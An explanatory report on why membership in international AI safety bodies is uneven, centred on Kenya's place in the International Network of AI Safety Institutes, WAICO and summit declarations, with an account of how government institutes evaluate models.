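# Kenya and other developing countries in international AI safety bodies: why membership is uneven and whose standards result

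## What AI safety institutes do and how their international network began

An AI safety institute is a government body, or an office with a government mandate, that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, cooperate through such bodies in an international network ("the Network"). The members are the United States, Canada, Kenya, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the Republic of Korea and Australia. Kenya is the only African member and the only one outside the World Bank's high-income group. Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa are not members.

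Observers explain the uneven membership in three ways. Some point to skills and money, since testing takes a good deal of both. Some say that poorer countries worry about different harms and have less use for the kind of testing the Network promotes. Others look at which countries were invited and who invited them.

Statisticians commonly use "developing countries" to mean the low- and middle-income countries in the World Bank's classification, which sorts economies by national income per person. For years this has put Kenya in the same broad group as China, whose firms build some of the world's most capable AI models. The classification also fits political usage badly, since Singapore is rich by the Bank's measure but belongs to the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Income per person is also a poor guide to whether a state can test an AI system, because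 a large middle-income country may have far more engineers than a small rich one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) referred in its mission statement to "countries at all stages of development" but gave no definition.

### The first institutes

The United Kingdom launched the first institute at the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its initial funding was £100 million, according to the UK Government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The United States followed under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards.

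In May 2024, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, set out the American institute's purpose. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) lists the mostly scientific gaps she wanted it to fill: frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) had no standard metrics, testing methods were immature, and governments hardly coordinated. According to the Atlantic Council (2024), Japan and Singapore also founded institutes within months of the Bletchley summit, and the EU set up an AI Office with a safety unit.

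The British and American institutes have since been renamed. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). By October 2026 Reuters was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The latest name probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, though Reuters did not connect the two. The center's job has changed less than its name, as Reuters still described a unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

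### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, using a stated method and scoring rule. For example, an institute might test whether a new model could help someone with little training break into a company's computers.

Members of the Network agree that evaluators must define the risk they are testing for before anyone develops or runs a test, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). The break-in is a model risk, a danger that comes from what the model is capable of. If a bank used the same model to screen borrowers and wrongly denied some of them credit, that would be a deployment risk, which depends on the place and the institution. A laboratory test of the model alone would reveal little about it. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to begin one step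 earlier, by identifying the decision that the result will inform and the findings that would change it. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice, along with INESIA's suggestion that evaluators short of money start with light tests and go deeper only where they see a signal.

An institute also needs access to the model it will test. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the institute can download them. Otherwise, it needs pre-deployment access, which is the developer's permission to test a model before its public release. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, granted the US institute this access in August 2024 through memoranda that were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety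 Institute*).

Even the British institute, which Bloomberg ranks as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, cannot be sure of keeping this kind of access. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told both firms to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's report published by CNA, described a request not to share models with the British institute before release. The administration then reversed its position, and on 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit, quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone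 else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Evaluators can write their own tasks or use a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that others have already used. A benchmark takes less work and allows comparison with earlier models, but if its problems have circulated online, the answers may have been in the model's training data. In the invented example, the institute builds fifty practice networks, each with a planted flaw and a hidden file that the model can retrieve to prove it got in.

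The evaluators then carry out capability elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best so that the result does not understate what it can do. They reword the instructions, adjust the model's settings, give it software tools and let it try again. These steps can change the result considerably. For example, if a model breaks into a particular network in one attempt out of twenty, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. An institute that allows one attempt will therefore report a very different figure from one that allows ten, though neither will have made a mistake. Best performance is not always the right target. When the question concerns everyday use, the Network's members accept tests under everyday conditions.

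Scoring is simple when the model either finds the hidden file or does not. Other tasks need a human or a second AI model to judge the result. A model that gets into 20 of the 50 networks scores 40 per cent, but with only 50 tasks that score is uncertain. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range from about 26 to 54 per cent. The members call such uncertainty estimates critical. They also want evaluators to check results, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did, because a task may fail when the test software crashes as well as when the model is weak.

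The last step is reporting the results. According to the AI Security Institute, the members agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, state how they elicited the model's performance, and explain their choices well enough for others to repeat the test. They also agree that non-specialists should be able to follow the headline findings. How much to publish is still in dispute. Canada's institute argues for the greatest possible transparency about purpose and method, but would withhold material that could help an attacker, such as test data on chemical and biological weapons or techniques for defeating a model's safeguards.

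In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the Network's first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights its developer, Meta, had published. They tested general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about a text given to the model. They wanted to find out what goes wrong when several governments test the same model. NIST's *FACT SHEET* (2024) reports that small differences in method and in the techniques for optimising the model could affect the results, so the elicitation problem arises even between institutes that are trying to agree.

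### Institute, network, standard, regulation

News reports often run these four together, and the confusion makes membership look more powerful than it is.

An AI safety institute tests models and gives advice. If it finds a dangerous capability, it can warn the developer and its own government, but its testing role does not give it the legal power to stop a release.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a forum where members compare methods, run tests together and look for common practice. It issues no binding rules. Its mission statement lists four priorities in cautious terms. Each begins with "We plan" and contains either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No member promised to run a particular test, share its results or accept another member's results.

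A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, measure or test something. Firms usually follow it by choice until a law or contract refers to it. A government agency may write the first draft of a standard without controlling the final text. In May 2026 NIST widened the scope of an AI consortium it had founded two years earlier, with more than 280 member organisations. According to NIST, one of the consortium's task groups works on "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then enter a standardisation process led by the private sector.

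A regulation binds the people and firms it covers, and those who break it can be penalized. The best-known AI regulation is the EU's AI Act of 2024. The EU's role can cause confusion because the European Commission takes part in the Network and also enforces parts of the Act through its AI Office. Its power to fine companies comes from the Act, not from its place in the Network.

The four can still influence one another. If several institutes agree on a method, it may become part of a standard, and legislators may later refer to that standard in a law. A country that never tests a frontier model itself could therefore have an interest in how the institutes choose their methods.

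### From Seoul to San Diego

The Network originated at the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the Bletchley summit. On 21 May 2024, ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU agreed a short text there, published by the UK Government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They listed steps they might take, including sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and building evaluations and data sets together. On the network itself, they stated only a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not define "key partners" or say how governments outside the group could become one.

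The British and American governments both claimed credit for the network. The British government announced an agreement to launch a network and said that the UK had "spearheaded" the global movement on AI safety. On the same day, Raimondo announced her own plans for a global network and a meeting near San Francisco. In September, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) dated the Network's launch to her announcement. The same release described the attendees as experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", which left room for governments without an institute.

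The members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US institute as first chair. The ten founding members were nine of the eleven Seoul signatories and Kenya, which had not signed the Statement of Intent. The other two signatories, Germany and Italy, had no seats of their own but belong to the EU, which had one. TIME reported that Raimondo told the meeting that advancing AI as quickly as possible, without thinking about the consequences, "isn't the smart thing to do".

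In their mission statement, the founders said their institutes were technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. Their four priorities were research, testing, guidance, such as on how to interpret test results, and inclusion. Under inclusion, they planned to share information and technical tools with countries in every region and "at all levels of development" so that more of them could take part in the science. Little of the money announced at the launch directly served that aim. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million, chiefly for research on synthetic content such as faked images and voices. The part for poorer countries was $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency, to build capacity and support research and safe use of AI in its partner countries, NIST reported. The Trump administration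 closed USAID in 2025.

In early December 2025, a year after the launch, the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The British government published its notice of the change on 9 December 2025, and Kenya is on the founders' list of November 2024, so some secondary accounts are wrong to date the renaming to February 2026 and to treat Kenya as a later entrant. The February date may come from a post on the San Diego talks that the British institute published that month under the new name.

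Officially, the new name marked a "re-focus". The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities, the pace of AI development and the need for the science of measurement to keep up. The ministry gave no reason for dropping the word "safety" and did not mention inclusion, one of the four founding priorities.

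*Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places the Network's name change in a series of similar ones. The civil-society project CADE, in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, saw a turn away from "a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks", but nothing in the British notice supports that reading. American politics is a likelier explanation. The US institute had dropped the word some months earlier, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) treats that as part of a wider turn away from safety under President Trump. If the Network wanted to keep the United States as a member, it had reason to follow, though no government has said that this happened. Even after the change, members went on publishing about dangerous capabilities in 2026, and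 Singapore and Canada still have "safety" in the names of their institutes.

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, as it completed its first guidance document on best practice. The AI Security Institute then listed the same ten members that had founded the Network.

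## Which countries belong to which AI safety bodies

Kenya is a lower-middle-income country. The Network's other nine members are eight high-income countries and the EU, whose 27 member states are all high-income. Four of the ten members are in Asia and the Pacific, three in Europe, two in North America and one in Africa. No government from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East is a member.

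Most other international bodies and agreements on AI are larger, and Kenya has joined many of them. In the table, Latin America includes the Caribbean, and South Asia includes Pakistan. Counts for the summit declarations are from the time of signing.

| Body or text | Year | What it does | Members | Africa | Latin America | South Asia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | 2024 | Compares test methods and runs joint tests | 9 countries and the EU | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
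| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | States shared concern about frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 2024 | States shared aims on safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Paris summit statement | 2025 | States shared aims on access, sustainability and trust | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 7 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
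| New Delhi declaration | 2026 | States shared aims on the benefits and spread of AI | About 90, counting organisations | No breakdown | No breakdown | No breakdown | Unconfirmed |
| Expert panel of the International AI Safety Report | First full report 2025 | Advises the scientists who write the report | Nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | Assesses risks, opportunities and effects | 40 individuals | No national seats | No national seats | No national seats | No national seats |
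| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | Brings governments together to discuss policy | Open to all 193 UN members | 54 | 33 | 8 | Yes |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 2026 | Promotes cooperation, capacity building and governance | 38 reported, 37 identified | 13 | 5 | 1 | Yes, on secondary evidence |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | Set out non-binding principles for trustworthy AI | Nearly 50 | 1 | 8 | 0 | No |
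| Council of Europe AI convention | 2024 | Binds its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 16 signatories in July 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Membership means something different for almost every body listed. Members of the Network can help design joint tests, while signing the Paris statement committed governments to no further work. Signatories of WAICO's founding agreement joined an organisation that barely existed when they signed. The totals therefore count participating governments but are a poor measure of how much any of them can do.

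### Four summits, four lists of signatories

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm, through misuse or by accident, and that governments should deal with the risks together. The signatories included Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent attached to it. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a separate statement. The three African signatories of the Bletchley Declaration joined the ministers' statement, as did Chile, India and Mexico, but Brazil and China did not.

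The number of signatory countries doubled to 58 in Paris in February 2025, while the focus shifted from dangerous capabilities towards access, jobs and energy use. Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa joined the three earlier African signatories, but the United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 attracted more endorsements, but its total of about 90 includes international organisations as well as states, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier totals.

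Signing these texts has had little to do with membership in the Network. Chile, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed at Bletchley, at the Seoul ministerial meeting and in Paris, as Kenya did, but unlike Kenya they are not members. The United Kingdom and the United States are members even though they did not sign in Paris.

The Global Index for AI Safety 2025 reportedly found that 6 of the 40 countries it surveyed had signed all five of the international declarations and initiatives it counted. Neither the figure nor the identity of the five is confirmed, so it is unclear whether they match the texts above. The sample also leaves out more than 150 of the UN's 193 members. If the index chose countries with active AI policies, as such rankings tend to do, 6 in 40 would overstate how common a full set of signatures is worldwide.

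### Expert panels and the UN Dialogue

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the writing. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated the African members. Panel members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers control the text.

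The UN has since created a scientific panel of its own. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, describe the steps that led to it. The Secretary-General first appointed an advisory body of 39 experts, whose final report was *Governing AI for Humanity*. The General Assembly passed resolutions on trustworthy AI and on capacity building, and then adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of the Pact for the Future. On 26 August 2025, it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution.

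According to Pan (2025), in *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the Panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, while governments use the Dialogue to discuss policy and look for agreement. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue tests models. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which the resolution scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

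The Secretary-General recommends the experts after an open call for nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. The 40 experts therefore come from at least 20 countries and at most 40, which is about a fifth of the UN's membership. Most developing countries will have no national on the Panel at any given time, however fair the selection. By contrast, every member state can speak in the Dialogue.

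Both rich and poor countries welcomed the resolution. Pan reports that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said it was essential that developing countries participate fully in shaping AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the new bodies would help build capacity, above all in developing countries.

Kenya's role in creating both bodies is less clear than some Kenyan coverage suggests. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* says Kenya helped establish them and co-facilitated the Global Digital Compact with Sweden. However, Sweden's partner in the final negotiations on the Compact was Zambia. Kenya may well have worked on the texts, as many delegations did, but the article is not good evidence that Kenya led the talks.

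### WAICO

WAICO is the newest body in the table and the only one China founded. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal that October at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies (aicentral, 2026, *China Plants The Flag*). For a year after Li's speech, no country formally announced that it was joining.

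On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an AI organisation. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there. It aims to promote international cooperation on AI and its global governance, and to keep the technology's development "beneficial, safe and fair", according to the ministry. The summary does not mention model testing, voting rules or funding.

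WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), although the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by Kenya's state broadcaster, KBC.

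The ministry named only a few of the World AI Cooperation Organization's 29 founders. A Reuters report in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) gives 10 African and 12 Asian signatories and names six others: Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela. The only full list is on an entertainment site, in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. It matches the Reuters figures and adds Nicaragua, the one country missing from them. The African founders on the list are Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. The Asian founders are Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

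An entertainment site is weak evidence for Kenya's membership in WAICO, but two better-placed sources also list Kenya. The AI newsletter aicentral names it among the ten African signatories, as does the membership annex in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, so it has a professional reason to get the list right.

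Kenya very probably signed the WAICO agreement, but there is still no official confirmation. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC's report on the founding named China and five other signatories, but not Kenya. By contrast, Ethiopia's innovation ministry publicly announced that country's membership, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). A statement from the Kenyan government or a published copy of the agreement with its signatures would settle whether Kenya signed. Sources also disagree about Egypt and Qatar. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) includes both among the signatories, but neither is in Supercar Blondie's list or SESEC's annex, and adding Qatar would make 13 Asian signatories, while Reuters counted 12.

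Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. This brought the total to 37, including 13 African members, and SESEC gives the same figures. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry was referring to 38 founding members by November. That number is less certain than the earlier ones because Mchunu is a blogger relaying a ministry briefing, but one more signature since July is plausible. The 38th country is not known. The ministry had called the first 29 countries "founding members" in July, so it evidently extends the title to later signatories.

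Mchunu also reports that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, has ratified the agreement. Signing a treaty of this kind usually shows only that a government intends to join, and it accepts the obligations when it ratifies. Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, said China was "taking the lead" in ratifying, so most of the other signatories had probably not yet ratified. It is unknown whether Kenya has.

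WAICO is likely to grow. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Chinese official who said in private that Beijing plans a vast expansion, mostly in the Global South. Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 training and research places over five years, and new cooperation centres for regional groups, including the African Union. Kazakhstan, another member, has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and wants a regional office for Central Asia, The Astana Times reports.

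It is uncertain how much technical work the members could do together. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, but it judges that most have limited technological capabilities. It leaves open whether they will shape common standards or adopt Chinese ones.

Kenya appears to be the only one of WAICO's 37 identified members that also belongs to the Network. According to aicentral, no major Western democracy signed in Shanghai. Brazil and South Africa belong only to WAICO, and India and Nigeria belong to neither body.

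### The OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. All its members support them, and other governments can adhere to them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) surveys participation in these principles and other agreements. The paper uses "Global Majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been socioeconomically marginalised and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. Unlike the World Bank's category of developing countries, this includes Chile and Uruguay, which are high-income.

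Nine developing countries adhere to the OECD AI Principles. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are OECD members, while Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere as non-members. Eight of the nine are in Latin America, which has no seat in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya has not adhered to the Principles.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Okolo and Raji call it the first binding international agreement on AI governance. In July 2025 it had 16 signatories, none of them from the Global Majority, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped to negotiate and draft it. Non-European countries are free to sign, and eight of them signed the Council's earlier convention on personal data, so Global Majority countries may still sign this one.

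These five countries make the table harder to read as a measure of influence, because membership lists do not record who worked on an agreement. Okolo and Raji argue that real inclusion means helping to start an agreement, and that signing a finished text is worth much less. By that test, a Latin American government that worked on the convention but never signed it may have had more say than an African government that endorsed a summit declaration on the day.

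### Is technical work the dividing line?

In the table, bodies that do technical work appear at first to be smaller than those that hold discussions or issue declarations. The Network has ten members, while the UN Dialogue is open to 193 countries. This makes practical sense, because ten institutes can agree on a test method more easily than a hundred can.

But only one body in the table tests models, so the first half of the rule rests on a single case. The second half has clear exceptions. The Council of Europe convention is a legal text with only 16 signatories, and hardly any countries outside the rich world have adopted the OECD principles, except in Latin America. The most direct comparison comes from Seoul, where the same hosts put several texts to governments within two days. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted both the plan for scientific cooperation and the Seoul Declaration,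 a general political statement that needed no laboratory, so the group was already small before anyone asked it to do technical work.

Regional shares also fit the rule badly. Africa has one of the Network's ten seats. It had 3 of 29 signatories at Bletchley, 3 of 28 at the Seoul ministerial meeting and 7 of 60 in Paris, counting the EU and the African Union Commission, and it nominated experts for 3 of the 30 countries on the International AI Safety Report's panel. These shares are all between 10 and 12 per cent, so African countries are about as scarce among the signatories of the summit declarations as they are in the Network, which tests models. Africa's share is 28 per cent in the UN Dialogue and 35 per cent among WAICO's identified members. The rule fits Latin America and South Asia better, because countries from both regions signed the summit texts and neither region has a seat in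 the Network. The percentages are rough because the Network has so few seats that a single Brazilian or Indian member would change the comparison.

The pattern in the table fits who convened each body at least as well. Rich countries launched the Network and hosted the first three summits, and Africa's share stayed near a tenth. When China invited countries to join WAICO, the share more than tripled. African governments also signed in large numbers when one of them was the host. After Rwanda held a summit in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 member states endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, according to Okolo and Raji. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose report comes from the China-based World Internet Conference, list both bodies under national efforts, the Network as an American initiative and WAICO as a Chinese one.

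None of this rules out skills, money or different priorities as causes, since rich conveners may also choose partners who can pay for laboratories. WAICO could help to separate these explanations. If it drafts the technical guidelines that Ma promised, and members with little testing capacity contribute substantially, that would show that technical work does not require a small group of rich countries. If Chinese institutes write the guidelines and the other members only sign them, WAICO will have many members, but even fewer countries will do its technical work than do the Network's.

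## How Kenya joined and what its membership has involved

Philip Thigo, who represents Kenya in the Network, had a seat on an international AI body before Kenya did. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed him, as an expert rather than a delegate of the Kenyan government, to the advisory body that later wrote *Governing AI for Humanity*. Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration the following month. In March 2024 President William Ruto made Thigo his special envoy on technology, and the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, with Kenya among the original co-sponsors.

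Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, writes in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* that no other African country had created such a post, and that Thigo was one of only six Africans on the UN body. Opoku attributes Kenya's rise to deliberate choices, beginning with the envoy's office. But Thigo's UN appointment came five months before the office existed, so Ruto seems to have given the post to someone who already had international standing.

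Kenya and the United States were considering cooperation on AI safety well before the Network had a list of members. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Facilitating Data Flows*, Gina Raimondo and Eliud Owalo, then Kenya's minister for the digital economy, mentioned "potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The statement was not binding. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced US-Kenya cooperation agreement on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Upskilling* dates it to 24 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert also records that the two countries agreed a month later to set up a strategic dialogue on AI.

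Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, named Kenya among the ten initial members on 18 September 2024, although it had not signed the Seoul Statement of Intent. The U.S. Department of Commerce said all ten had "expressed a shared ambition to advance the science of AI safety", and Raimondo spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". Both remarks could have applied equally to Nigeria or Rwanda, which had signed the same summit texts as Kenya.

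*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Germany and Italy were potential members at the time of the Seoul summit, but that the September announcement confirmed Kenya would "instead" be the final member at that stage. The EU's seat already covered both countries, and the US announcement did not mention Kenya taking a place meant for either of them, although the word "instead" suggests that it did.

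It is also unclear whether Kenya applied or waited for an invitation. Two Kenyan reports from the time of the launch, KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* and Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, describe Kenya as joining without explaining how.

### Who fills the seat

The founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described themselves in their mission statement as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". Kenya belongs to the second group. Thigo represented Kenya in San Francisco, and his office is the most likely holder of the seat, although the American announcements name only the country. Opoku places the office within the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs, and describes it as a diplomatic mission for emerging technologies.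 That role only loosely fits the "government-backed scientific office" that NIST had named as the alternative to an institute.

Kenya does not appear to have a government institute with staff who test AI models. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS noted that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would establish one. This was less unusual then than it would be now, because most of the institutes were only months old and France had not named one either. The more established institutes employed about 20 to 30 people, mostly technical experts. France has since created INESIA, but nearly two years after the launch there is no public sign of a comparable Kenyan body. A small team inside a ministry might have gone unnoticed, but the Kenyan government publicises its place in the Network and would have good reason to publicise such a team too.

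The names of two Kenyan organisations could suggest otherwise. One is the AI centre at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT), which Thigo formally established in December 2025. JKUAT (2026) calls it Kenya's national AI hub, and in July 2026 it joined a UN-supported network of AI centres on four continents. Its stated purpose is capacity building. The other, which is not a government body, is the AI institute of the African Centre for Technology Studies, a Nairobi think tank. Mboyah writes in *Kenya's Inaugural AI Institute to Advance Innovation, Research* that the institute works on research, policy and training. Either organisation might one day supply evaluators to the state, and the university centre already has Thigo's backing.

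Kenya's part in the launch was mainly diplomatic. Over two days, participants discussed synthetic content, risk assessment and the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models adaptable to many uses). Kenya and the other nine members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Thigo told a plenary session that the Network should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations". NIST does not list Kenya among the governments that promised research money or among the leaders of the first joint test.

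CSIS suggested that the most mature institutes take on more of the work while members such as Kenya and Australia contribute in more specialised ways. Kenya's part in later joint tests, which included Swahili, fits that suggestion, since Kenya can offer language knowledge without a large laboratory.

### Strategy, policy and law at home

The envoy represents Kenya abroad, but the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy leads most AI policy work at home. It launched the Kenya National AI Strategy 2025–2030 on 27 March 2025, four months after the San Francisco meeting. Consultations began in April 2024. In *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, traces the preparatory work to a 2019 report on AI and blockchain. To prepare the Government of Kenya's *Kenya National AI Strategy Draft for Public Validation*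 (2025), officials assessed the country's readiness for AI and interviewed key informants.

The strategy has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Four "enablers" support them: governance, talent, investment, and ethics and inclusion. *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026) describes the strategy's main aim as turning Kenya from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of home-grown products, with agriculture, health care and financial services among the priorities.

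The strategy has no separate pillar for safety and addresses it through governance and ethics. Thiga describes the result as a soft regulatory framework with a strong focus on data governance. This approach is reasonable for deployment risks, such as a lender's misuse of personal data. It is less relevant to model risks, the subject of most of the Network's work, because a data rule cannot show whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

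The strategy acknowledges that Kenya underinvests in local research and development and has too few advanced AI experts. It proposes to attract more investment, teach AI at every level of education and create an AI task force to help oversee the work. Thiga reports that the timeline for these oversight arrangements is still undecided.

Most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies, Thiga writes. The National Research Fund, the main local public funder, called for proposals in 2025 on uses of AI in cultural heritage. Larger sums come from a UK–Kenya challenge fund, Google, Canada's International Development Research Centre and a science foundation that the Gates Foundation supports. Microsoft, Google and IBM also run research laboratories in Nairobi.

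Foreign money has helped Kenyan researchers work on local languages and health, but it is a weak basis for a testing institute. Models change every few months, so evaluators need steady salaries, and grants end when donors lose interest. USAID closed within a year of its pledge to the Network, which showed how quickly funding can end. An institute that relied on Google's grants would also find it awkward to publish a damaging result about a Google model.

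Kenya's electricity grid is also not yet stable or flexible enough for the country to become a hub for data centres and model training, according to Brookings' *Shaping Africa’s inclusive and trustworthy digital future*. But it should not prevent Kenya from setting up a modest institute, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and evaluators can rent computers abroad.

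The ministry is also preparing Kenya's first national policy on AI and emerging technologies, which officials intend as a framework above the strategy. Its lead partner is KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy organisation. The process began with a workshop in late 2025, and the ministry then formed a committee with members from government, universities, civil society and start-ups. It wants expertise in AI safety, among other subjects. Wilfred Omondi, an adviser at the British High Commission in Nairobi, told the news site iAfrica that the UK government's role was to finance the process and offer expertise where needed. Kenya therefore depends on money from another member of the Network even for policy work, which needs no laboratory. The committee's membership is broad, however, and the funding does not prove that Britain is writing the policy.

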